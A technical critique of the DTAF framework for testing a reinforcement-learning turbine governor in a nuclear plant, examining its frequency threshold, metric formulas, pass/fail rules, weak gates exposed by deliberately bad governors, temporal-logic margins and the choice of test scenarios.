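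The two scores measure performance, so their thresholds need not come from a safety limit. A threshold for GLFI could come from an agreement with the grid operator about how closely the plant must follow its schedule. For TSS, the value of 1.00 depends mostly on scaling, since the score divides each quantity by a reference value. One reference is 60 hertz-seconds of accumulated frequency error, equivalent to a 0.1 Hz error throughout a ten-minute run. The paper does not explain why 60 is acceptable. It shows how the references for valve movement and reversals were calculated, but these are the most the valve could physically do in ten minutes, so they give little indication of how much wear the plant can accept.

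### The 49 Hz gate

The frequency threshold is too low, which is a more obvious fault. Ibrahim and Lim model a 60 Hz grid but set the under-frequency trip at 49.00 Hz, so the frequency can fall by 11 Hz, or 18%, before a controller fails this gate. No large grid would still be operating normally after such a drop.

Grid operators start load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, after a much smaller fall, so that the remaining generators can keep up with demand. In most of North America, load shedding begins at about 59.3 to 59.5 Hz. In continental Europe, where the nominal frequency is 50 Hz, it begins at 49.0 Hz, and generators generally have to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz. The most likely explanation for DTAF's threshold is that it came from a 50 Hz grid and nobody converted it, although the paper does not confirm this.

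A drop in grid frequency also affects the reactor, because it slows the electric motors that drive the coolant pumps. Slower pumps carry less heat away from the fuel, so many plants shut the reactor down when the pumps' supply frequency gets too low. One US plant's specifications set this trip at 57.5 Hz, and the Salem Study System guide gives 56.5 Hz.

| Event | Frequency | Fall from nominal |
|---|---|---|
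| First load shedding, North America | About 59.3 to 59.5 Hz | 0.5 to 0.7 Hz |
| Low-frequency trip for reactor coolant pumps | 57.5 Hz or 56.5 Hz | 2.5 or 3.5 Hz |
| First load shedding, continental Europe | 49.0 Hz | 1.0 Hz |
| DTAF gate on a 60 Hz grid | 49.00 Hz | 11.0 Hz |

The plant with the 57.5 Hz setting also trips when coolant flow drops below 91% of normal. Flow is roughly proportional to pump speed, so a grid frequency of about 54.6 Hz would cause this second trip. At 49 Hz, flow would be about 82% of normal. A run could therefore pass DTAF's frequency gate after reaching two conditions that would each have shut down a real reactor.

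A more useful gate could start from the pump trip. The frequency falls toward the setpoint, so the relay and simulator errors are added this time. If the relay can be wrong by 0.1 Hz and the simulator by 0.3 Hz, both assumed values, the gate is 57.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 57.9 Hz. Avoiding load shedding as well would require a gate above 59.5 Hz.

The choice between these values would change the verdict. For full-power runs in a supplementary set, Ibrahim and Lim report a median lowest frequency of 58.956 Hz with the SAC governor and 58.949 Hz with the PID and fuzzy controllers. These medians are about 1 Hz above 57.9 Hz but only about 0.15 Hz above 58.8 Hz, the 60 Hz grid's proportional equivalent of 49 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. With a gate at 59.5 Hz, at least half of the runs with each controller would fail, including runs with the SAC governor that Ibrahim and Lim report as passing.

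The paper defines unsafe time as the number of seconds that the frequency spends outside a band, but it adds to the uncertainty by not giving the band's limits. The lower limit may be the trip threshold of 49.00 Hz. The paper does not indicate the upper limit, so an outside reader cannot recalculate the unsafe time.

### The conference slides

Ibrahim's slides for a Korean Nuclear Society conference, *Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, give different numbers for the same framework. They list constraints for the reactor, the turbine and the grid.

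| Quantity | Slides | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 2,800 °C | Fuel at most 1,500 °C |
| Reactor pressure | Below 15.5 megapascals | No gate |
| Turbine speed | Below 3,600 rpm | At most 1.10 of nominal, with overshoot up to 5% |
| Grid frequency | Within 0.5 Hz of nominal | At least 49.00 Hz |

The slides' constraints come from very different points in the chain of limits. The temperature is a damage limit, close to the melting point of the fuel. The pressure is about the normal operating value for a pressurized-water reactor, and a turbine driving a two-pole generator on a 60 Hz grid normally turns at exactly 3,600 rpm. Used as gates, the pressure and speed constraints would fail any controller as soon as the plant was running normally. They are probably a rough description of the model's operating range, not intended as pass/fail criteria.

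Only the frequency constraint would have worked as a gate. It requires frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of 60 Hz, and the median runs in the paper would fail its lower limit of 59.5 Hz. The paper's temperature limit is much stricter than the one in the slides, and its frequency limit is much looser. The paper omits the slides' pressure limit, and its model has no pressure equation to support one.

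It is unclear which set came first. The slides are undated but appear to be from the Korean Nuclear Society's autumn meeting, which the *2025 KNS Fall Conference* (2025) programme lists for 29 to 31 October. Ibrahim and Lim submitted their paper on 5 October and revised it on 2 November. The slides may describe an earlier version of the project, or the thresholds may have changed during the revision. The slides describe a reward based on fuzzy rules, while the paper uses a fixed formula, so the two may describe different trained networks.

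The difference does not prove that anyone adjusted the thresholds to suit the results. The paper's training procedure is some evidence against this, because it ends any run that breaks a safety gate, so the gate must exist before training. But the claim that the thresholds were fixed in advance now needs better support than the authors' word. Ibrahim and Lim say their configuration files are under version control, and they offer their code and raw results on request. A file with the final thresholds, dated before the first test of the final controller, would largely settle the question.

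Nuclear plants change their limits and have an established way to record the changes. Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010), which covers three US plants, begins with a log of every revision. In the fourth revision, engineers changed the entry for North Anna's high-pressure trip because the analytical limit had risen from 2,381.3 to 2,391.3 psi, and they cited the document that justified the new limit.

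Some of the log's entries record changes that a reviewer might question. In the sixth revision, Dominion changed its analysis of a flux-rate trip at the Kewaunee plant so that the setpoint already installed there could stay. The log at least helps a reviewer who doubts the new analysis find where it changed.

The owner of a learned controller could keep the same kind of record for its gates. Each entry would give the plant limit and its source document, the allowances for instrument and simulator error, the resulting threshold and the date. The owner should give a copy to the regulator or another independent party before testing starts, since a file that only the developer holds is easy to replace. If a threshold turns out to be wrong, as 49 Hz almost certainly is, the owner can correct it, record the reason and retest every controller against the new value.

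## Turning thresholds into metrics and a pass/fail rule

A gate compares one number with a threshold, but a test run produces thousands. Ibrahim and Lim's simulator calculates each plant variable 20 times a second for ten minutes, which makes 12,000 values per variable. A metric reduces these to a single number, and the choice of metric matters as much as the threshold.

### DTAF's metrics

Ibrahim and Lim use five main metrics. Total Time Unsafe (TTU) adds up the seconds that a run spends beyond each safety bound:

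TTU = time with fuel above 1,500 °C + time with rotor speed above 1.10 + time with frequency outside its band

Rotor speed is expressed as a fraction of its nominal value. TTU counts each broken bound separately, so a run that breaks two bounds at once for three seconds has a TTU of six seconds. This doesn't affect a gate that requires TTU to be zero. TTU is less useful for comparing two controllers that fail, because the simulator ends any run that breaks a safety bound. A controller that was about to recover can therefore get the same TTU as one that was losing control of the plant.

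Overshoot (OS) uses only the highest rotor speed, ω, in the run:

OS = 100% × (highest ω − 1), or zero if ω never exceeds 1

The Grid Load-Following Index (GLFI) uses the average gap between the plant's electrical output P and the demand L, ignoring its sign:

GLFI = 1 − (average of |P − L|) / (ΔL + 1 MW)

ΔL is a reference load change of 4% of 600 megawatts, or 24 megawatts. The divisor is ΔL plus 1 megawatt, which keeps it away from zero. Perfect tracking gives a GLFI of 1, and an average gap of 25 megawatts gives 0.

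The Transient Severity Score (TSS) is a weighted sum of four quantities, each divided by a reference value:

TSS = 0.50 × E/60 + 0.20 × M/90 + 0.20 × R/11,998 + 0.10 × OS/5

E is the accumulated frequency error in hertz-seconds. M is the total movement of the valve command, where 1 is the valve's full travel, and R is the number of times the command changes direction. Lower scores are better.

The Composite Robustness Score (CRS) combines the other metrics:

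CRS = 0.40 × S + 0.30 × (1 − TSS) + 0.15 × (1 − M/90) + 0.15 × GLFI

S is 1 if TTU is zero and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a safe run has 12 hertz-seconds of frequency error, 1.8 full strokes of valve movement, 120 reversals, 1% overshoot and an average tracking gap of 0.5 megawatts. Its TSS is 0.100 + 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.020, or 0.126, and its GLFI is 0.98. Its CRS is 0.400 + 0.262 + 0.147 + 0.147, or about 0.96. Frequency error makes up most of the TSS, and the 120 reversals hardly affect it.

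### The two decision rules

The first rule applies to each scenario separately. A run passes only if it meets all four conditions:

- TTU is zero.
- TSS is at most 1.00.
- GLFI is at least 0.90.
- Overshoot is at most 5%.

The second rule covers the portfolio of eight scenarios. A controller must pass the first rule in every scenario, have a mean CRS of at least 0.90, and have an average action entropy between 0.10 and 2.00.

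The per-scenario rule is essential because the mean CRS does not reliably catch unsafe runs. A run that breaks a safety bound loses 0.40 but can still score up to 0.60. A controller with six perfect runs and two unsafe runs that each score 0.60 would have a mean CRS of (6 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.60) / 8 = 0.90, which meets the threshold for the mean.

The mean CRS is much stricter about transients than the TSS gate. With perfect tracking and a motionless valve, the CRS of a safe run is 1 − 0.30 × TSS, so a mean of 0.90 requires an average TSS of no more than 0.33. A controller with the permitted TSS of 1.00 in every scenario would have a mean CRS of at most 0.70 and fail the portfolio rule. The TSS gate still matters for isolated bad runs. For instance, seven perfect runs and one with a TSS of 2.00 could have a mean CRS of 0.925, which is above 0.90 even though one run exceeds the TSS limit. But a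 developer who designs to the published TSS limit of 1.00 will probably fail the mean CRS requirement.

### Action entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. During training, the SAC network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each plant state, and the training program draws a valve command at random from that curve and squeezes it into the allowed range. A narrow curve has low entropy because the draws are nearly the same each time.

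Ibrahim and Lim express entropy in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. If a controller chooses between two commands with equal probability, its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An entropy of 0.10 nats corresponds to choosing one of two commands about 98% of the time, and 2.00 nats is slightly less than the entropy of eight equally likely commands.

The band is meant to exclude networks that are stuck at an extreme or behave erratically. However, the meaning of its limits depends on how the quantity is calculated, and the paper gives no formula, describing it only as a "proxy" calculated on a fixed sampling grid. If it is the standard entropy of a continuous command between −1 and 1, it can never exceed 0.69, so no network could fail the upper limit. If the grid divides the commands into separate cells, the maximum depends on the number of cells, and the upper limit has no effect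 with fewer than eight.

A more basic problem is that the tests use no random draws, so the network always gives the same command for the same inputs and the width of the curve no longer affects the valve. A network with an acceptable entropy could still swing the valve wildly. Removing the random draws can also change how well a network performs. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a study of real faults in reinforcement-learning software, includes this change among the mistakes developers make after training. Testers therefore need to run the network in the mode the plant will use.

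The lower limit may even penalize steady control. In the disturbance the paper plots, the entropy proxy peaks at about 0.40 and collapses within 0.6 seconds, which Ibrahim and Lim present as a sign of confident control. If the proxy then stayed at zero, its average over a ten-minute run would be at most 0.0004, and the network would fail the gate. The caption does not give the value after the collapse, so the proxy may not have stayed at zero.

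PID and fuzzy controllers have no action entropy because they calculate a single command from their inputs instead of drawing it from a bell curve, so the portfolio rule is undefined for them. If a tester counted their entropy as zero, both would fail however well they controlled the plant. Entropy could stay in the report as a diagnostic, but it should not affect the verdict. A fairer gate against erratic behavior would limit how much the command may change when the inputs change slightly, which a tester can measure for any controller. Ibrahim and Lim list a measure of this kind, the local Lipschitz estimate, as future work.

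### What the thresholds allow

The TSS gate is mainly a limit on frequency error. If overshoot is within its own 5% gate, the overshoot term is at most 0.10. The movement and reversal terms cannot exceed 0.20 each, because their reference values are physical maximums. These three terms therefore total at most 0.50, so rough valve control alone cannot push TSS above the limit of 1.00. Exceeding that limit also requires an accumulated frequency error above 60 hertz-seconds, an average of 0.1 Hz over the whole run.

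The gate allows twice as much frequency error when the valve barely moves and there is no overshoot. The frequency could then be 1 Hz low for two minutes, well below the level at which North American load shedding begins.

Valve reversals have almost no effect on the score. A valve that reverses once a second, or 86,400 times a day, makes 600 reversals in a run, which adds 0.20 × 600 / 11,998, or 0.01, to TSS. The formula can also miss reversals, because it counts one only when the valve command moves one way in one time step and the other way in the next. If the command pauses for a single step of 0.05 seconds before turning back, the reversal isn't counted. Comparing each movement with the last nonzero one would fix this.

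The GLFI gate is lenient for a different reason. It averages tracking error over the run, so a run can pass despite a large miss if the miss is brief. A 24-megawatt miss lasting 60 seconds averages 2.4 megawatts over the run. Dividing by 25 gives 0.096, so GLFI is 0.904 and the run passes, even though the plant missed the entire reference load change for a minute. The gate effectively allows 1,500 megawatt-seconds of total error, however it is distributed. A miss of 150 megawatts, a quarter of the plant's output, would reach that limit in ten seconds, and the run could still pass.

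The verdict also depends on how long the simulation runs. With the same one-minute miss, a controller fails a five-minute run with a GLFI of 0.808 but passes a twenty-minute run with 0.952. A developer could therefore turn a fail into a pass by adding quiet time at the end. If a suite uses averages, it needs to record the start and length of the averaging period with its thresholds.

### Hard gates, weighted scores and temporal logic

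One hard gate per limit is the easiest design to audit. A reviewer can trace each threshold to a plant document, a failed run shows which limit was broken, and good behavior elsewhere cannot cancel the failure. But a verdict alone gives little information. Runs with 4.9% and 5.1% overshoot get opposite verdicts although they are almost identical, and a run with 0.5% gets the same verdict as one with 4.9%. Hard gates also suit valve wear less well, because damage builds up gradually and the acceptable amount depends partly on maintenance costs.

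A weighted score works well for tuning because it shows whether a small change helped. Ibrahim and Lim tuned their PID and fuzzy controllers with such a score and added a penalty of 100 for each failed gate. In a pass/fail verdict, however, the weights determine how much of one kind of harm is equivalent to another. In CRS, for example, breaking a safety bound worsens the score by 0.40, the same as raising TSS by 1.33. No plant document contains that equivalence, and it would be hard to defend to a regulator. The published algorithm makes better use of CRS by first separating the controllers that passed every gate from those that did not, and only then ranking them.

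Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons, such as "rotor speed is at most 1.05", with terms such as "and", "or", "always" and "eventually within 30 seconds". A program can check a run against an STL requirement and report whether it passed or failed, and by what margin. Ibrahim and Lim plan to add STL but have not yet used it in their gates.

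*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives rules for calculating the margin. For an upper limit, the margin is the threshold minus the value, and for a lower limit it is the value minus the threshold. When two requirements are joined by "and", the margin is the smaller of their two margins, and for "or" it is the larger. For "always", the margin is the smallest over a period, and for "eventually" it is the largest.

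STL can express a much better tracking gate than an average. Suppose the plant must come within 5 megawatts of demand no later than 30 seconds after a load change, and then stay there for 60 seconds:

always (load change → eventually within 30 s, always for 60 s, |P − L| ≤ 5 MW)

A controller that does not respond to a 24-megawatt step for a minute still has an error of 24 megawatts throughout the 30 seconds in which it should have settled. Its margin is 5 − 24, or −19 megawatts, so it fails. A controller that gets within 2 megawatts after ten seconds and stays there passes with a margin of at least 3 megawatts. Adding quiet time to the end of the run changes neither result.

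*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* interprets this kind of margin as how much disturbance a signal can take before the verdict changes. In the second case, a simulator error of up to 3 megawatts at any moment could not turn the pass into a fail. If the owner has already subtracted an allowance for simulator error from the threshold, this margin is in addition to that allowance. According to *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026), a positive margin proves that a run meets the requirement and a negative margin proves that it does not. A margin of exactly zero proves neither, so the tester should record in advance whether an overshoot of exactly 5% passes.

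Margins in different units are hard to combine, so the last column of the table divides each margin by the distance between the variable's normal value and its limit. The run in the table is invented, and its frequency gate is the 57.9 Hz value derived earlier.

| Limit | Worst value | Margin | Share of normal distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor speed at most 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.02, or 72 rpm | 0.40 |
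| Frequency at least 57.9 Hz | 58.9 Hz | 1.0 Hz | 0.48 |
| Fuel at most 1,500 °C | 900 °C | 600 °C | 0.88 |

If the tester writes speed as a fraction, the smallest margin is 0.02 and speed looks like the tightest limit. If the tester writes it in revolutions per minute, the smallest margin is 1.0 and frequency looks tightest, although the plant behaved the same way. The last column avoids this problem because its values have no units.

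Poor scaling can also make a safe run look dangerous. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a requirement that a car's speed stay below 50 or its engine exceed 2,700 rpm. In one run the speed never exceeds 5, which leaves a margin of 45. Dividing that margin by 2,100, the largest possible margin for the engine, gives 0.02, as if the run had nearly failed. Dividing it by 50, the largest possible margin for speed, gives 0.9.

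Another weakness of STL margins is that they usually depend on a single moment. A controller that lets speed reach 1.04 once has the same speed margin as one that keeps it there for ten minutes. Accumulated wear must be tracked as a separate running total, which STL can then compare with a limit. STL formulas are also easy to get wrong.

For most suites, it makes sense to set a hard gate for each limit and report the scaled margin beside each verdict. STL is worth the extra effort where a requirement depends on timing, and a weighted score can rank the controllers that pass.

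### Checking the gates before use

Most of the faults in DTAF's gates are visible from the formulas, and a tester could have found them without running the SAC governor. A check of this kind has five steps:

1. Calculate the range that each metric can take, using its formula and the plant's physical limits.
2. Write a controller that tries to fail each gate, and run it.
3. Write controllers that are unacceptable for a stated reason, and run them through the whole suite.
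4. For each gate, look for a run that fails it and passes all the others.
5. Run a controller already known to be acceptable, and confirm that it passes everything.

A requirement can be written so that it is true whatever the plant does, and then no controller can fail it. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people who knew temporal logic to translate plain-language requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a vehicle should exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay above it for 20 seconds. A participant wrote instead that at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every car meets this version, even a parked one, because its speed either is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds,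 when the "if" doesn't apply, or stays above 100 throughout. Replacing "if" with "and" corrects the formula.

Even with a sound formula, a controller can pass a particular test for the wrong reason. The tracking requirement above applies only after a load change, so every controller passes it in a scenario with constant load. Dokhanchi and colleagues provide an algorithm that detects runs in which the trigger never occurred. Listing the number of triggers beside each verdict would give a reviewer much the same information. The plant model can also make a gate vacuous, for example if the simulated governor does not affect the measured quantity.

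A gate can also be so strict that every controller fails it. Suppose a gate required the plant's output to come within 5 megawatts of the new demand within half a second of a 24-megawatt step increase. The tester can check whether this is possible with a controller that opens the valve at full speed as soon as demand changes. Even without the delay in the valve mechanism, the turbine in Ibrahim and Lim's model would add only about 5 megawatts in that time, so no controller could pass.

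The next table shows whether four deliberately bad governors would pass, using approximate results calculated from DTAF's published formulas and constants. Demand rises by 24 megawatts after one minute and stays at the new level. The calculations assume that frequency and rotor speed remain at their nominal values. The last two governors follow the load correctly apart from the fault described.

| Bad governor | GLFI | TSS | CRS | Per-scenario rule |
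|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves the valve | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.87 | Fail |
| Ignores the step for 50 seconds | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.99 | Pass |
| Moves the valve up and down by 1%, reversing every second | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Pass |
| Reverses the valve at full speed at every time step | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.73 | Pass |

Only the governor that does nothing fails, and even that one would get a perfect CRS of 1.00 in a scenario with constant load. The mean CRS would disqualify the last governor if it shook the valve in every scenario. If it shook the valve in only two scenarios and was perfect in the other six, the mean would be about 0.93, enough to pass. The two middle governors score well above 0.90, so the portfolio score wouldn't disqualify them either.

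These results suggest two repairs. The STL tracking gate would fail the governor that waits 50 seconds, and a separate limit on reversals, based on what the valve's maintenance schedule allows, would fail both governors that shake the valve. The tester should then rerun all the bad governors, since repairing one gate can open a gap elsewhere. The plant's existing PID governor is a natural choice for the known acceptable controller in step 5, which is needed to detect a suite that rejects everything.

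A gate is redundant if passing another gate guarantees passing it. DTAF's 10% overspeed bound is redundant because any controller that meets the 5% overshoot gate also meets the bound. Keeping a redundant gate does no harm if it documents a separate plant limit, but passing both gates does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

Ibrahim and Lim use correlations to argue that their metrics are not redundant, but correlation is the wrong test because it depends on how the three controllers they tested happened to behave. A gate is redundant only if every possible run that fails it also fails another gate. GLFI and TSS had a correlation of −0.90 across the tested scenarios and controllers, which on its face suggests considerable overlap. Even so, the GLFI gate is not redundant, because the governor that never moves the valve fails it while passing the TSS gate with a TSS of zero.

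Software can check larger suites for redundant requirements. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for a signal that meets all the other requirements but violates the one being checked. If no such signal exists, the requirement is redundant. The tool must relate thresholds on the same variable, or it could treat "above 1.05" and "above 1.10" as unrelated.

The same tool can find conflicting requirements. In an irrigation example by Zamponi and colleagues, one rule requires a strong flow of water at some point between 10 and 40 minutes after every moment. Another requires that any strong flow soon drop to almost nothing for 30 minutes. That low period can fill the first rule's entire window, so no controller can obey both. The tool identified the two conflicting rules in under a second. But an earlier tool by two of the same researchers accepted some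 impossible sets of requirements, so a tester should try a checking tool on cases with known answers.

The bad governors in the table have obvious faults, but a badly trained network may fail in subtler ways. Thomas and colleagues deliberately trained faulty networks to measure how good a set of tests was. They analysed 2,787 online posts about reinforcement-learning problems, derived 15 types of fault and built eight into a tool. They tried the tool on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and controlling a humanoid robot, with SAC among the training methods. The faulty networks helped distinguish strong test sets from weak ones.

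The owner of a learned governor could do the same by training some versions too briefly, others always from the same starting state, and others with a poorly weighted reward. Each fault needs several trained copies, because training is partly random and one copy may turn out well by chance. The test conditions should also differ from those used in training. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that tests in modified environments revealed some faults that tests in the training environment missed.

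A faulty network may pass because the gate is weak or because the fault did no harm, so the tester has to examine the run and decide whether the plant's behavior was acceptable. With a handwritten bad governor, the tester has already judged the behavior unacceptable, so a pass means the gate needs repair. The tester should finish these checks and record any new thresholds before running the candidate controller.

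## Choosing the test scenarios and the number of runs

A gate's result applies only to the runs tested. A governor that passes every gate during a small load increase may still fail when demand drops, a sensor sticks or the plant starts from half power. The tester therefore needs scenarios that represent the conditions the controller will face in service, and enough runs to support the owner's claim.

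### Building the list

The safety analysis is a good place to start, because it already lists the events that the plant must withstand. US reviewers judge that list using the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (NUREG-0800, 2007). Its Chapter 15 sorts events by how often they are expected to happen. Anticipated operational occurrences, such as a turbine trip, a dropped control rod or a loss of offsite power, are expected at least once in a plant's life. Postulated accidents, such as a break of the largest coolant pipe, are not expected to happen, but the plant must still withstand them. The 2007 text is the latest final revision of the chapter's introduction listed in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, which also lists a draft from July 2023.

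The failure of a single control component counts as an anticipated occurrence, so a malfunctioning governor belongs on the list. For every other event, the tester can ask whether the governor could cause it and whether the governor keeps acting while it happens. The second question matters when a steam pipe breaks, for example, because the turbine loses steam and a governor that tries to hold turbine power opens its valve, which draws even more steam. The safety analysis normally takes no credit for help from non-safety equipment, but the tester still has to check that the governor doesn't make the accident worse.

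One event usually needs several scenarios. In the NRC's example, an analyst studying a turbine trip chooses one set of assumptions to produce the highest coolant pressure and another to produce the smallest thermal margin for the fuel. The analyst can drop a case only after showing that another is worse. Starting power, fuel age and the permitted drift of each variable all affect the result. Twelve disturbances, four power levels, three stages of the fuel cycle and six conditions of the sensors and valve would make 864 scenarios. A simulator can run that many, and an owner who prefers a shorter list should justify each omission.

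Load following should have its own entries in the scenario list because it is part of normal operation. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, puts operational transients in Condition I, the most frequent of its four classes. The list should include the largest and fastest power increases and decreases the owner plans to offer the grid, and some runs should last for hours so that changes in xenon have time to affect reactivity.

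Grid disturbances are easy to confuse. In a loss of load, the generator can no longer deliver its power, but the plant's own pumps keep running. The NRC's *Loss of Nonemergency AC Power to the Station Auxiliaries* covers a different event, in which the pumps also lose power. A list of test scenarios for a governor needs both, along with the sudden loss of another power station and slow swings of power between regions. Recorded grid frequencies are a good source for these scenarios.

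Sensor and actuator faults often stay hidden until something else happens. A speed sensor stuck at its normal value looks healthy while the speed is normal, so the tester has to combine the fault with a load change. To find less obvious combinations, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways in which a learned controller's action can be unsafe. The controller may omit a necessary action, act in the wrong context, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. For example, a delayed frequency signal could make a governor open the valve too late, just as the frequency is recovering.

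### DTAF's eight scenarios

Each DTAF scenario lasts 600 seconds, and the main set starts at 600 megawatts. Ibrahim and Lim also reran the set from 80% of that power. They say there are eight scenarios, but their equations define only seven.

| Scenario | What happens | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Demand stays constant | No change |
| Gradual increase | Demand rises between 120 and 300 seconds | 24 MW |
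| Sudden increase | Demand steps up at 60 seconds | 24 MW |
| Sensor noise | Two fixed tones distort the measured frequency, and noise also affects measured power | 0.003 and 0.002 Hz; power noise not given |
| Parameter ramp | Some plant parameters drift | Neither the parameters nor the rates |
| Cascading fault | Demand rises from 120 to 210 seconds and falls below normal from 360 to 420 seconds | Not given |
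| Combined | Several of these disturbances act together | Not given |

The parameter ramp, the cascading fault and the combined scenario are meant to be the hardest. Because their sizes are missing, a reader cannot tell whether they are severe, and cannot repeat them without asking Ibrahim and Lim for the files.

The cascading fault is less demanding than it sounds because its two disturbances are far apart. Demand returns to normal for 150 seconds between them, and the modeled turbine has a three-second lag. A well-tuned governor will have settled long before the second disturbance begins, so the first adds little to the difficulty of the second.

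The sensor noise is also mild. It consists of two tones that add up to at most 0.005 Hz, a quarter of the 0.02 Hz deviation that the training reward treats as calm. The tones have frequencies of 0.6 and 1.2 Hz, so the pattern repeats every 1.67 seconds, or 360 times in a run. Filtering out those two frequencies would remove all the noise. Real sensor noise changes from moment to moment, and real sensors also drift and fail.

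DTAF's reference load change, 4% of output, is a reasonable size for frequency regulation, in which a plant continually adjusts its output by a few percent. Load following involves much larger changes. The European Utility Requirements, a specification that a group of European power companies maintains for new reactors, call for daily cycles between 50% and 100% of rated power, at 3 to 5% a minute. In a 600-megawatt plant, output would change by 300 megawatts in each half of the cycle, more than twelve times the change in DTAF. Westinghouse plants are typically also designed to handle sudden steps of 10%, which would be 60 megawatts here.

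DTAF's ramp is also slow. It adds 24 megawatts in three minutes, or about 1.3% a minute. At 3% a minute, a fall from full to half power would take nearly 17 minutes, too long for a ten-minute run. The microreactor study described earlier, though a less formal test than DTAF, trained its network on a fall from 100% to 55%.

The next table compares a fuller list for a governor with the closest DTAF scenarios.

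| Source of scenarios | Examples for a governor | Closest in DTAF |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated occurrences | Turbine trip, loss of load, dropped rod, loss of feedwater | None |
| Postulated accidents | Steam pipe break while the governor keeps acting | None |
| Load-following duties | Ramps between 50% and 100%; 10% steps up and down | A 4% rise, as a ramp and as a step |
| Grid disturbances | Loss of another power station; loss of the grid; regional power swings | Two demand changes of unpublished size |
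| Sensor and actuator faults | Stuck, drifting or missing sensor; sticking valve | Fixed noise; drifting parameters |

Ibrahim and Lim acknowledge several of these gaps. Their plans for future work include missing sensor signals, sticking and stuck valves, startup, low-load operation and recorded grid disturbances. For now, a pass in DTAF mainly supports a claim about small load increases with healthy instruments.

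### Searching for a controller's weak points

Ibrahim and Lim use "adversarial" to describe scenarios that are severe. In software testing, the word usually refers to a search for inputs that defeat one specific controller. DTAF's fixed list of scenarios makes the comparison between governors fair but doesn't probe for weaknesses that only the SAC governor has.

A simple governor shows how much a fixed list of test scenarios can miss. Suppose the governor always moves the valve to the position at which the plant's steady output would equal demand. In DTAF's model, the valve and turbine lags delay the response by about 3.3 seconds in total. After the 24-megawatt step, the average gap over ten minutes is about 24 × 3.3 / 600, or 0.13 megawatts, and GLFI is 0.995, the same as for the ramp.

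If demand instead swings smoothly between 24 megawatts above normal and 24 megawatts below, each full swing involves 96 megawatts of change. With a delay of 3.3 seconds and one full swing every T seconds, the average gap is roughly 96 × 3.3 / T megawatts. One swing every five minutes gives a gap of about 1.1 megawatts and a GLFI of 0.96. One swing a minute gives a gap of about 5 megawatts and a GLFI of 0.80, so the governor fails the 0.90 gate even though the disturbance is no larger than the step it handled almost perfectly.

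A better governor could pass this test by also reacting to how fast demand is changing and opening the valve slightly early to make up for the delay. But reacting to rates of change amplifies noise, so its worst scenario would probably be a noisy demand signal. Each controller has its own weak points, and a list of scenarios written in advance can include them only by luck.

To search for scenarios that fail a gate, the tester describes a disturbance with a few numbers, such as its size, start time and period, and sets a credible range for each. The simulator runs the controller on an initial set of scenarios from those ranges. A program then calculates the smallest scaled margin to any gate for each run, using the margins from the previous section. An optimizer proposes new scenarios that are likely to have smaller margins, the simulator runs those, and the process repeats until a margin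 becomes negative or the budget runs out. The search needs margins because a pass result alone gives the optimizer no information for choosing the next scenarios.

Ibrahim and Lim tuned the PID and fuzzy controllers with differential evolution, which could also search for difficult test scenarios. The method keeps a group of candidates and creates new ones by shifting the best candidate by a scaled difference between two others. A new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. Their PID settings allow 15 candidates per generation and up to 50 generations, so the same settings would let the method try up to about 750 scenarios in search of increasingly difficult ones.

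Other searches train the opponent, as in work by Feng and colleagues on self-driving cars, cited by Ibrahim and Lim, where reinforcement learning trains the surrounding vehicles to expose rare failures. A trained opponent can react to the controller during a run, for example by cutting demand just after the valve has opened. That makes it stronger than a disturbance fixed at the start, but it can also behave in ways no real grid would.

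The tester should therefore choose the credible ranges as carefully as the thresholds. Without them, a search could produce a test with a swing every two seconds, which no governor could follow through a turbine with a three-second lag. As with the gates, the tester should check that some controller could have passed. The tester should record the ranges, optimizer, number of runs and random seed before the search starts, and the gate can then require that the smallest margin found is positive. If the owner wants to claim that the network is better than a PID controller, the tester should run a search of the same size on the PID controller.

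A search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that none exists. A neural network may behave badly in a small region that the optimizer never enters, particularly if the margins nearby show no sign of a problem. Running several searches from different starting groups reduces this risk but does not remove it. A search also cannot estimate the probability of failure, because it concentrates on the worst conditions regardless of how often they occur.

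### Keeping scenarios out of training

A learned controller can do well in a test because it was trained on the same scenarios. A held-out scenario is one that nobody used to train, tune or select the controller, so a pass is evidence that the controller can handle something new.

Senczyszyn and colleagues show how large the difference can be with a learned controller that steers a drone. The drone kept a minimum distance from obstacles in every run under baseline conditions. Its success rate was 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%. Because wind is now part of the training, a different test is needed to measure how the drone handles unfamiliar conditions.

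DTAF has very little that is held out. Its training has five phases:

- Phase 1 uses steady operation and a ramp.
- Phase 2 uses steady operation and the gradual load increase.
- Phase 3 uses sensor noise and the parameter ramp.
- Phase 4 uses the cascading fault.
- Phase 5, the "final exam", uses the combined scenario only for evaluation, with the network's weights frozen.

The network could leave a training phase only after an evaluation with no safety breaches. The requirement for zero unsafe time in these scenarios therefore partly repeats a test the network had to pass during training.

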